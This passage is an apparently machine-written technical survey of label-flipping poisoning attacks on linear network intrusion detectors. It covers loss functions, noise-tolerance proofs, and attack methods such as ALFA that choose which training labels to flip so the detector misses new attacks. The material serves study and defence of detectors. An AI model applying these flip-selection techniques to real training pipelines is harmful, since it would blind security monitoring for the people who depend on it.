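# Label-Flipping Attacks on Linear Intrusion Detectors

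## Linear intrusion detectors and where their labels come from

An intrusion detection system is a program or device that monitors a computer or network for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. Some of these systems apply rules that security experts wrote. Others learn a rule from past traffic records, each labeled "attack" or "benign". In a label-flipping attack, someone changes some of the labels, but not the records themselves, before the system trains on the data.

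The simplest learned rules are linear. They add up weighted measurements and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels harm such a rule, and much of the disagreement stems from differences in how the rule learns and who or what supplied its labels.

### From packets to a score

*Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2020) separates host-based systems, which read one machine's logs and system calls, from network-based systems, which look only at traffic. The volume of traffic makes it hard to store and inspect every packet, so many network-based systems work from flows, which are collections of packets that share attributes such as addresses, ports and protocol. Routers and switches can summarise flows and send the summaries to a collector. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export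 (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) sets out the internet standard for doing so.

A typical flow record holds start and end times, the number of packets and bytes, and the control flags seen. These fields yield features such as average packet size or the average gap between packets. Leaving out most of the packets' content saves a great deal of space, but an attack that consists of a malicious database command inside an ordinary-looking web request may leave no trace in the counts.

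Each flow is now a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d). A linear classifier holds one weight per feature, w, and an offset b, and computes the score

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Suppose x₁ is the number of packets in thousands, x₂ is the duration in seconds, w = (0.8, −0.5), b = −1 and the threshold is 0. A flow of 3,000 packets in two seconds scores 2.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.4 and raises an alarm. A flow of 1,000 packets in two seconds scores 0.8 − 1 − 1 = −1.2 and passes.

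Training means choosing w and b. Write y = +1 for a record labelled attack and y = −1 for one labelled benign. A loss function puts a price on each record, and training looks for the weights with the lowest total price. The common losses depend only on the product ys, which is positive when score and label agree:

- squared loss, for least squares: (1 − ys)²
- logistic loss, for logistic regression: ln(1 + e^(−ys))
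- hinge loss, for the linear support vector machine (SVM): max(0, 1 − ys)

Take the flow that scored 0.4 and a far more blatant one with a score of 4, and let both be real attacks.

| Score | Recorded label | Squared | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | attack (correct) | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | benign (flipped) | 1.96 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 4 | attack (correct) | 9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | benign (flipped) | 25 | 4.02 | 5 |

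Under every loss function, flipping the label increases the loss far more for the blatant attack than for the doubtful one. With logistic loss, the increase is exactly the score s, since ln(1 + e^s) − ln(1 + e^(−s)) = s. Training then shifts the weights to reduce the loss, so a record that was easy to recognise can strongly affect the rule once its label is wrong. Squared loss is 9 for the blatant attack even with the correct label, because it penalises any distance from the target, including overshoot.

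Linear discriminant analysis instead computes its linear rule from the mean of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, setting w = Σ⁻¹(μ_attack − μ_benign). Flipping a record's label removes that record from one class's mean and includes it in the other's.

*From Flows to Words* (2025) fits logistic regression and a linear SVM to UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled traffic, with a penalty on large weights. In some runs it also multiplies each record's loss by the inverse of its class's frequency, so a record labelled as the rarer class counts for more, even if its label is wrong.

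### Why linear rules survive

A linear detector scores a flow with one multiplication and one addition per feature. *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026), a comparison of detectors for networked medical devices, timed logistic regression at 0.05 microseconds and the paper's own preferred method at 66.24. But logistic regression reached an F1-score of only 61%, against 97.83% for the preferred method. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks caught).

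Speed also doesn't decide the choice between linear and more complex detectors for most networks. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), ensembles of decision trees took between 8.6 and 37.3 microseconds per flow on a single processor core, or about 27,000 flows a second at the slowest. The case for simple models is better on small devices. Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection* that complex models remain impractical there, though they propose small decision trees instead. *LiteShield* (2026) still includes logistic regression and an SVM among its six candidates for such devices, but a nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate.

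Linear detectors are also attractive because an analyst can interpret their weights. In the example above, every extra thousand packets adds 0.8 to the score. This works only if the analyst understands the features. *EdgeDetect* (2026) fits logistic regression to principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original measurements, so a large weight explains little. Loosening the penalty on large weights raised the average size of the weights from 0.543 to 0.691 but improved detection only modestly. *EdgeDetect* takes this as a sign that linear rules were near their limit on those components.

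### Counting errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 flows, of which 40 are attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Benign | 48 | 912 | 960 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, 30/40 = 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign records that do, 48/960 = 5%. Even with an FPR of only 5%, 48 of the 78 alarms are false.

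Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.2%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 96%. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026), logistic regression reached 99% accuracy on about seven million records, but its F1-score for the "infection" class was 0.19. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which flipped labels on vehicle sounds, states that the collapse of one class can lower accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. If attacks make up 4% of traffic, a detector can miss all of them and lose only four percentage points of accuracy.

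Each threshold has its own TPR and FPR, and this pair is called the operating point. Lowering the threshold adds both true and false alarms. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random attack record scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three attacks score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and four benign flows score 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the TPR from 100% to 67% and the FPR from 50% to 0%. Of the twelve pairs of one attack and one benign flow, the attack scores higher in ten and ties in one, so the AUC is 10.5/12 = 0.875. A good AUC does not guarantee a usable operating point, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If 5 is added to every score, the AUC stays at 0.875, but a detector with its threshold still at 0 raises an alarm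 on every flow.

### How a flow gets its label

Routers export flow records without labels, so someone has to add them. In *Machine Learning for Encrypted Malware Traffic Classification*, Anderson and McGrew (2017) named inaccurate ground truth as one of two main reasons machine learning had been slow to produce results in network security.

Analysts' verdicts are the most reliable source of labels and the slowest, according to Molina-Coronado and colleagues. Signature tools, which match traffic against patterns of known attacks, take much less work. In *Generating Labeled Flow Data from MAWILab Traces for Network Intrusion Detection*, Kim, Sim and Choi (2018) inferred labels for flows by combining packet information with the logs of such tools. These tools flag some benign traffic and miss some attacks, so some dataset builders label unflagged traffic "background" instead of benign. When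 builders label it benign, an attack without a signature enters the training set as normal traffic.

Researchers who need many labels often stage the attacks themselves. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run a controlled network, launch an attack at a known time, and label the traffic in that window malicious and the rest normal. The timing must be precise, because an error mislabels the flows at the edges of the window.

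The matching rule can also go wrong. HERA, a labelling tool introduced in *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025), looks up each flow in a ground-truth file and labels it benign if nothing matches, so one missing line can cause a whole attack to be labelled benign. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) relabelled flows without payload as benign, except for port scans, because they might show no typical malicious traits. That may well be right, but one such decision can determine thousands of labels. Some traffic gets no definite label. The CIDDS-001 dataset marks part of its outside traffic as "unknown" or "suspicious", categories that *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) found troublesome for training.

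A security vendor may also get labels from customers, who report missed attacks or mark alarms as false. The nearest documented parallel is spam filtering, where Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, list accidental clicks and misunderstood feedback buttons among the sources of wrong labels. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, observe that each participant has complete control over its own records and labels, but these are only a small part of the training data.

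Most of these routes can let in deliberately false labels as easily as mistaken ones. An intruder could edit the ground-truth file or use an analyst's account, a customer could dismiss real alarms, and a federated participant could relabel all of its own data. Signature tools are a less direct route because an attacker must usually change the traffic to get a wrong label, which also changes the features. These examples do not establish whether attackers get such access in practice.

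### Random flips and chosen flips

Frénay and Verleysen sort honest errors by what they depend on. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of being wrong. If the chance depends only on the true class, the noise is class-conditional. If a signature tool missed 20% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of benign flows, it would mislabel eight attacks and about ten benign flows among the 1,000 flows above. Even with that 1% false-alarm rate, nearly a quarter of the records labelled "attack" would be benign.

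Both cases count as random flips because the features do not affect which labels are flipped. Honest errors can also depend on the features. For example, when a signature tool misses every flow of a new attack, its errors fall in one region of the data. A theorem about random flips does not cover such errors.

An attacker may instead select the records whose relabelling does the most damage. The resulting rule may be quite different from one learned with the same number of random flips. Frénay and Verleysen leave these chosen flips out of their survey.

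### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states the assumptions about the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge. An attacker may want an intrusion detector to miss attacks, and the natural method is to relabel attacks as benign. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this to a quantum classifier. That classifier is not one of the linear rules above, but the result shows the direction of the effect. The classifier missed no attacks when 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack labels were flipped. At 15%, it missed 38.7% of attacks, and its false alarms fell.

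An attacker who relabels benign records as attacks has the opposite goal, which is to cause so many false alarms that the detector becomes useless to its operators. An attacker may also want the detector to make errors of every kind. NIST notes that this may require flipping labels on a large percentage of the data, but that label flipping works well against a few selected targets when the attacker controls the labelling.

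An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model and its settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. In between, an attacker might have similar traffic, train a substitute model on it, and choose label flips that damage the substitute, hoping they will also damage the real detector.

The flip budget is the number or share of labels the attacker can change. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) give their attacker 1,500 flips among 50,000 images, or 3%. A budget given as a percentage should state which labels it is a percentage of, especially where attacks are rare. Relabelling ten of the 40 attacks above changes 1% of all labels but 25% of the attack labels.

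*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) defines label flipping as an attack in which the attacker changes labels but not feature values. An attacker who injects new records has more freedom because he can choose extreme feature values as well as the labels. NIST also uses "label flipping" for newly created examples with wrong labels, so attack budgets from different papers are not always comparable. In clean-label poisoning, the reverse case, the attacker supplies the records and someone else labels them.

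Evasion happens after training and doesn't change the rule. The sender of the 3,000-packet flow could stretch it from two seconds to three, which lowers its score from 0.4 to −0.1, below the threshold. A label flipper instead changes the weights, so the detector applies the altered rule to every later flow.

### Three views of the damage

Some hold that linear classifiers tolerate flipped labels because random errors largely average out and leave the direction of the decision boundary much the same. Others hold that a few chosen flips ruin such a classifier because an attacker can place every error where it shifts the boundary most. A third view is that the effect depends on the data, so the same number of flips may be harmless on one set of traffic and ruinous on another.

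A single result can support more than one of these views. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by seven points and of a linear SVM by five, while a random forest stayed comparatively stable. The seven-point loss could be interpreted as tolerance or as serious damage. On network traffic, that judgment would first depend on whether the loss affected the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The views also differ on whether such laboratory results apply to real networks, and on whether defences and formal guarantees hold once an attacker plans around them.

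## The case that linear classifiers tolerate mislabelled traffic

A linear detector with 20 features learns 20 weights and an offset, too few numbers to memorise the labels of 100,000 training flows. A nearest-neighbour detector copies the label of the most similar training record, so it repeats a wrong label whenever similar traffic appears. A linear detector can change how it classifies one flow only by moving the whole boundary, and thousands of correctly labelled flows limit that movement during training. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019) describes the restriction to linear rules as a form of regularisation, a limit that keeps a learner from fitting the noise.

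This shows only that one wrong label on an ordinary flow has little effect on the classifier. The stronger claim is that even flipping one label in five at random leaves the direction of the classifier's weight vector unchanged. For least squares, this is a theorem with a short proof.

### Why the direction survives

Let Y be a flow's true label, again +1 or −1, and let Ỹ be the recorded one. Suppose an attack's label flips with probability ρ₊ and a benign flow's label with probability ρ₋, whatever the flow's features. The recorded label then averages 1 − 2ρ₊ among attacks and −1 + 2ρ₋ among benign flows. One formula covers both cases:

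average of Ỹ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)Y + (ρ₋ − ρ₊).

Least squares sets the weights to w = T⁻¹c. Here T is the covariance matrix of the features, which holds how much each one varies and which ones vary together, and c lists the covariance of each feature with the label. Flips leave every feature value in place, so T stays the same. In c, the constant ρ₋ − ρ₊ drops out, because a constant has no covariance with anything. What remains is (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)c, and so

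w̃ = T⁻¹(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)c = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)w.

Least squares also chooses the offset so that the average score equals the average label. Each flow's score therefore changes from s to

s̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)s + (ρ₋ − ρ₊).

As long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, the flows keep their order from least to most suspicious. Only the length of w and the position of the threshold relative to the scores change. If the two flip rates are equal, the last term is zero and a threshold of 0 classifies every flow the same way as before.

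This example has four equally common kinds of flow, described by packet count (in thousands) and duration (in seconds), both measured from their averages. The labels come from the signature tool in the earlier example, so ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.01.

| Packets | Duration | True label | Average recorded label | Score, clean labels | Score, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
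| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1 | −0.98 |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −0.98 | −1 | −0.98 |

The features have variances 2.5 and 1 and covariance 0.5. With clean labels, c = (1.5, 0), which gives w = (0.667, −0.333). With the tool's labels, c = (1.185, 0), which gives w = (0.527, −0.263). The tool's labels therefore scale both weights by 1 − 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.79.

The proof still holds with a fixed penalty on squared weights, which replaces T by T + λI, because λ does not depend on the labels. Weighting records by their recorded class, as *From Flows to Words* did in some runs with other losses, can invalidate the proof, because the flips then change the weighting and therefore T.

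Linear discriminant analysis also keeps its direction, w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the gap between the mean attack flow and the mean benign flow. Mislabelled flows move the two recorded means towards each other along the line that joins them, so the gap shrinks but points the same way. Among 40 attacks and 960 benign flows, the same tool labels 41.6 flows "attack" on average, 9.6 of them wrongly, and 958.4 "benign", 8 of them wrongly. The gap shrinks to 1 − 9.6/41.6 − 8/958.4 = 0.76 of its true length.

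The shared covariance Σ also changes, because each recorded class now contains some of the other. But the total spread T does not change, and the part of it between the class means lies along δ both before and after the relabelling. The new covariance is therefore Σ + aδδᵀ for some number a. Multiplying this matrix by the old weights Σ⁻¹δ gives a multiple of δ, so the new weights are a multiple of the old ones. This assumes the method pools the two classes in proportion to their recorded sizes.

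### The price in data

The proof applies to averages over unlimited data. In a finite sample, c has to be estimated, and random flips shrink its true value but not the sampling error.

If attacks and benign flows are equally common and each label flips with probability ρ, the true covariance between a feature and the label shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original value. The labels are still half +1 and half −1, so the error in estimating that covariance stays about the same for a feature that is only weakly related to the label. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flows, so a detector needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many flows to restore the original ratio of covariance to error.

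| Flip rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records needed, relative to clean labels | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |

*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* contains the same factor in a more general result. At a noise rate of ½ − Δ, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error and d measures how rich the family of rules is. For a linear rule, d is the number of features plus one. The factor 1 − 2ρ equals 2Δ, so halving the gap between the noise rate and ½ quadruples the data needed.

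Mislabelling increases the amount of data needed even more when attacks are rare. If 4% of flows are attacks and 20% of all labels flip, 22.4% of the records end up labelled "attack", and only one in seven of those is a real attack. The labels now vary far more than the clean ones did, which makes the estimate of c noisier. A weakly informative feature then requires about 12.6 times as much data as it would with clean labels, instead of 2.8 times. A network that exports millions of flows a day may be able to collect that much, but a team with a few hundred confirmed intrusions probably can't.

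### From counting disagreements to ranking flows

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits Angluin and Laird with bringing random label noise into learning theory. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) studies a learner that knows only that fewer than half the labels are wrong on average, which is enough to estimate the noise rate. Angluin and Laird showed that the natural strategy, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels, is intractable in general. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm for one important family, the k-CNF formulas, which are lists of conditions that must all hold, each offering at most k alternatives.

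Practical detectors avoid that search by minimising a smoother loss, and Manwani and Sastry (2013) examined whether smoother losses are equally tolerant. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) defines a loss as noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels yields a rule with the same error rate on clean data as training on clean labels. Squared loss meets this standard for linear rules when both classes have the same flip rate. With unequal rates it can fail because the threshold moves, even though the direction of w stays the same. Hinge loss fails even with equal rates, a result that *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) attributes to Manwani and Sastry.

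Much of the earlier theory assumed equal flip rates and classes that do not overlap. Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013) dropped both assumptions. The longer version of that work, *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016), describes the noise by the share of wrong labels in each recorded class. For the signature tool, the shares are 23% for "attack" and 0.8% for "benign". If the two shares add up to less than 1, ranking flows by how much more probable their features are under attack than under benign traffic gives the same order for clean and noisy data. The ROC curve is therefore also the same, though the best threshold differs.

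The condition is mild. The work grew out of a neutron detector for nuclear safeguards, where gamma rays could make up about half of the training pulses labelled "neutron". The result also doesn't require a linear classifier. But it concerns the ideal ranking, which a linear score can reproduce only if that ranking is linear in the features. When it isn't, the loss function determines which imperfect linear rule the detector learns, and label noise can change which rule that is.

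### Which losses keep the guarantee

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, split the loss under noise into two parts. If each label flips at rate ρ, a record with score s costs on average

(1 − 2ρ)·ℓ(ys) + ρ·[ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s)].

The first part is the ordinary loss, scaled down. The bracket is the sum of the score's losses under the two labels. If that sum is the same for every score, the bracket adds the same amount to every rule's loss, so noise cannot change which rule has the lowest loss. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, proved that a loss preserves the ranking of all rules under such noise only if the sum is constant. They also proved that the linear loss, 1 − ys, is essentially the only convex loss with this property.

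| Loss | Sum at score 0 | Sum at score 1 | Sum at score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.63 | 4.04 |
| Squared | 2 | 4 | 34 |

Least squares keeps its direction under label noise, even though squared loss has the least constant sum of the four losses. The expected squared loss under noise is 1 + s² − 2(1 − 2ρ)ys, where s is the score, y the true label and ρ the flip rate. The noise affects only the last term, so the best response is to multiply every score by 1 − 2ρ, which a linear rule can do by shrinking w and b by that factor. With hinge and logistic loss, noise adds loss mainly on records with large scores, and tilting the boundary may be the most efficient way to lower those scores. Neither loss is guaranteed to preserve the direction exactly, and Weerasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which linear SVMs degraded significantly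 with 5% of labels flipped.

The linear loss also has a drawback. Longer weights can always reduce it, so training must cap their length, and the best rule under the cap points along the average of yx over the training records. Van Rooyen and colleagues call this the mean classifier. It ignores T, so if packet count and byte count rise and fall together, it counts the same evidence twice. A strong enough penalty on the weights of a linear SVM keeps every score s between −1 and 1, where hinge loss equals 1 − ys, so the SVM becomes the mean classifier. Strong regularisation can therefore give an SVM the immunity that hinge loss otherwise lacks.

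When the two classes have different flip rates, no useful loss is immune to the noise at every pair of rates. Van Rooyen and colleagues recover a guarantee by giving the two recorded classes equal total weight. If the loss values for the two possible labels always sum to the same constant, noise then only rescales the balanced error and adds a constant. Equal class weights do not give logistic or ordinary hinge loss this guarantee.

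When missed attacks and false alarms aren't equally harmful, flipped labels can lead to wrong decisions even if the flip rates are equal. Suppose an operator wants an alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 25%. In an example from Tripathi and Hemachandra, the true chance is 20% and 30% of labels flip. The chance that the traffic is labelled an attack is then 0.4 × 20% + 30% = 38%, so the detector raises an alarm that the operator didn't want.

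### Four examples that defeat logistic loss

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) showed how badly the guarantee can fail. Boosting combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. The paper's construction uses only two simple rules, the feature values x₁ and x₂, so the vote is a linear classifier without an offset. The result covers logistic loss and every other "convex potential", a smooth convex loss that falls towards zero, without ever rising, as ys grows.

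The data consist of four examples, all with true label +1:

- one at (1, 0), far on the correct side
- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers"
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller"

The number γ is small. A rule that looks only at x₁ gets all four right, because x₁ is positive in each.

If 10% of labels are flipped at random and γ = 0.01, the logistic loss for the example at (1, 0) is lowest at a score near 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% chance of the label +1. This keeps w₁ at about 2.3, which adds only 0.023 to the scores of the other three examples, although their loss is also lowest near 2.2. The remaining way to lower the loss is to raise w₂, which raises the puller's score by five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's. The minimum is at about w = (2.3, 18.8), where the puller scores 0.96 and the penalizers score −0.16, so the rule misclassifies half the examples, no better than random guessing.

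Least squares and the mean classifier respond differently to the same four examples, again without an offset.

| Rule | Weights, clean labels | Errors | Weights, 10% flipped | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | grow without limit | 0 of 4 | (2.3, 18.8) | 2 of 4 |
| Least squares | (1.03, 11.0) | 2 of 4 | (0.82, 8.8) | 2 of 4 |
| Mean classifier | (0.258, 0.0075) | 0 of 4 | (0.206, 0.006) | 0 of 4 |

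Least squares is perfectly noise-tolerant here, but it is still useless because it misclassifies the penalizers even when trained on clean labels. The theorem only compares a rule trained on noisy labels with the same rule trained on clean ones, so it doesn't guarantee a good detector.

Long and Servedio proved that such a data set exists for every convex potential and every noise rate between zero and one half. Stopping training early doesn't help, and neither does capping the sum of the absolute weights, although with the cap the error only comes arbitrarily close to one half. This does not contradict the immunity of the heavily penalised SVM, because the proof requires a smooth loss and hinge loss has a corner at 1.

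### How much the counterexample matters

One reply is that the failure comes from the linear model class rather than the loss, as Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*. Long and Servedio's own explanation is compatible with this. A linear rule has to trade many errors with small loss against a few with large loss, whereas a flexible rule could give every flow the same low confidence. This defence is awkward for intrusion detection because it keeps logistic loss but gives up the linear detector. It also implies that the small number of parameters, which protected the rule from memorising errors, causes the failure.

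A more useful reply is that real traffic may look nothing like the four examples. Lee and Barber proved a bound for linear rules trained with losses such as logistic and hinge, on two conditions: extreme feature values must be very rare, as in a bell curve, and the data must not pile up on any plane through the origin. With n records and d features, the expected loss on clean data then exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

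√ρ + √(d log n / n) / √ρ.

As the noise increases, the first term of the bound grows slowly and the second falls, so a few flips may help. When a boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights of logistic regression grow without limit, and a small number of wrong labels prevents this. For 20 features and 100,000 flows, the bound is lowest at a flip rate of about 5%, if one ignores the unknown constants. Lee and Barber warn that it is a worst-case bound and that clean labels may well be better on ordinary problems.

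The four examples violate the second condition, since each lies on a line through the origin that holds at least a quarter of the data. Raw flow records probably violate both conditions. Byte counts can be enormous, and a yes-or-no feature such as a control flag puts every flow without the flag on one plane. Taking logarithms of the counts would help with the first problem but not the second. The bound makes tolerance plausible for well-behaved features, but it does not establish tolerance for a typical flow table.

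### When flips depend on the features

All the exact results so far require flips that do not depend on the features. In the proof for least squares, this assumption allows one pair of rates, ρ₊ and ρ₋, to describe every flow.

If the labelling tool misses 40% of the attacks at (2, 1) in the first table but labels the other three kinds of flow correctly, it still mislabels only 20% of attacks overall. The average recorded labels become 0.2, 1, −1 and −1, so c = (1.1, −0.2) and w = (0.533, −0.467). The clean weights were in the ratio 2 to −1, but the new ones are nearly equal in size. This turns the boundary by about 15 degrees, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

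A weaker guarantee holds if every flow's chance of a wrong label stays below one half. For a loss with a constant sum, van Rooyen and colleagues give a bound that builds on work by Ghosh and colleagues: the noise multiplies the loss on clean data by at most 1/(1 − 2m), where m is the highest flip rate for any flow. If the loss is the plain count of errors and m is 40%, the factor is 5. So if the best linear rule errs on 2% of flows, the rule that best fits the noisy labels errs on at most 10%, and if the best rule makes no errors, the rule fitted to noisy labels makes none either. But this result requires minimising the count of errors, which Angluin and Laird found hard, and the bound no longer holds once m reaches one half. A signature tool that misses a new attack gives all of its flows the wrong label, which already puts m at 100%, and an attacker can produce the same pattern on purpose.

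## The case that a few chosen flips do serious damage

Random flips spread wrong labels thinly over all the traffic, and least squares averages them out. An attacker who chooses which records to flip can put each wrong label where it does the most harm. The proof for least squares then no longer applies, because it assumes that flips don't depend on the features. In experiments on linear SVMs, chosen flips have usually done more damage than the same number of random ones. But attackers had to flip more than a few labels, about a quarter on average, to reduce the classifier to guessing.

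### The attacker's problem

Suppose an attacker can change at most L of the n training labels. The attacker replaces the true labels y₁, …, yₙ with new labels z₁, …, zₙ, at most L of which differ from the old ones, so as to

maximise the error of f_z on correctly labelled data,

where f_z is the rule that training produces from the labels z. The problem has two levels because the attacker's maximisation contains the defender's minimisation. To learn what a set of flips does, the attacker has to train the classifier on it.

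*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) poses the problem for SVMs in a slightly more general form. It assigns each label a difficulty of flipping and limits the total difficulty of the attacker's flips. A label in a closely watched file could be rated harder to flip than one in a customer's feedback form. In the experiments, however, all labels were equally hard to flip.

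Trying every combination of flips is impractical. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues gave up on a full search after running it for a month on a 12-core workstation. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) classes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Judging each record once against the original classifier is also unreliable, because every flip changes the classifier that the next flip will act on.

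An attacker needs only a set of flips that does enough damage, not the best possible set. A heuristic that finds such a set proves that the classifier is at least that vulnerable, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust, since a better search might succeed.

### Turning the boundary

For least squares, the effect of a flip has an exact formula. As before, measure the features from their averages and let T be their covariance matrix. Flipping the label of record i changes the weights by

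Δw = −(2/n) yᵢ T⁻¹xᵢ,

and the changes from several flips add up. The average of yT⁻¹x over all records is w itself. If a share ρ of the labels flips at random, the weights therefore change by −2ρw on average, which shortens them without turning them. This is the earlier theorem in another form. An attacker can instead pick flips that all push the weights sideways, in the same direction.

The four kinds of flow from the previous section show the difference. Each makes up a quarter of the traffic, and the clean weights are (0.667, −0.333). In every row below, 20% of all labels flip, split evenly between attacks and benign flows.

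| Flipped records | New weights | Turn of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.4, −0.2) | 0° |
| Attacks at (2, 1) and benign flows at (−1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0° |
| Attacks at (2, 1) and benign flows at (−2, −1) | (0.4, −0.6) | 30° |
| Attacks at (1, −1) and benign flows at (−1, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 53° |

In the second row, the sideways pushes from the two classes cancel, so the attacker does no better than random flips would. In the last two rows, the pushes add up. The offset stays at zero because equal numbers of labels flip in each direction.

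Suppose a new attack arrives at (1, −2.5), with slightly more packets than average in a much shorter time. The clean rule scores it 1.5 and raises an alarm, but the rule in the last row scores it −0.1 and lets it pass. The four original kinds of flow stay on the correct side until the attacker flips more than 25% of all labels, whereas random flips would have to reach 50%. Past the attacker's 25% threshold, the rule misclassifies half the traffic.

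With a linear SVM, the effect of a flip also depends on how confidently the classifier got the record right. Hinge loss is zero for any record with the correct label and a score beyond 1, so such records do not affect the boundary. If an attacker flips one of these labels, the record's loss becomes large, and training can reduce it by moving the boundary towards the record. A wrong label on a doubtful record near the boundary adds much less loss, as in the first section's example, so training can leave the boundary mostly where it was.

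In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) describe an attack that mostly flips the labels of records the SVM classifies confidently. To coordinate the flips, the attack also draws a random boundary and is more likely to pick attack and benign records that this boundary classifies correctly. Flipping such records of either class pushes the SVM's weights away from the random boundary. The attack generates many sets of flips, trains an SVM on each and keeps the most harmful set. The paper also proposes a correction to the SVM's kernel matrix as a defence.

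The effect of a flipped record on an SVM's boundary should also depend on C, the setting that weighs training errors against the penalty on large weights. At a low C, nearly all records contribute equally to the weights, as in the mean classifier, so one flipped record among hundreds changes little. At a high C, a handful of records near the boundary can determine where it lies, and a flipped record may become one of them.

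### How many flips it takes

The attack that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2012 is called ALFA, for adversarial label flip attack. It replaces the two-level problem with an easier one, which is to find labels that the original SVM fits badly and a retrained SVM fits well. If the retrained SVM agrees with labels that the original finds absurd, the boundary must have moved a long way. The algorithm works as follows:

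1. Train an SVM on the clean labels and compute each record's loss with its label kept and with its label flipped.
2. Select the flips that lower the retrained SVM's loss most relative to the original SVM's loss, within the budget.
3. Retrain the SVM on the new labels, and return to step 2 until the selection settles.

During the search, a label may be partly flipped. The record then enters training twice, once with each label, and each copy has its own weight. This turns step 2 into a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. At the end, the algorithm flips the labels with the largest flipped fractions. It usually settled within five to ten rounds, and 300 records took about three seconds.

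Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler strategies: random flips, flipping the records nearest to the boundary, and flipping those furthest from it. They used ten public data sets, with equal numbers of records from each class, 800 test records and 60 repetitions. The table gives the share of labels each strategy had to flip before a linear SVM trained on 200 records was wrong half the time, which is no better than chance.

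| Data set | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 40.2% | 82.6% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| acoustic | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| satimage | 45.4% | 70.3% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| gisette | 47.0% | 61.8% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| dna | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
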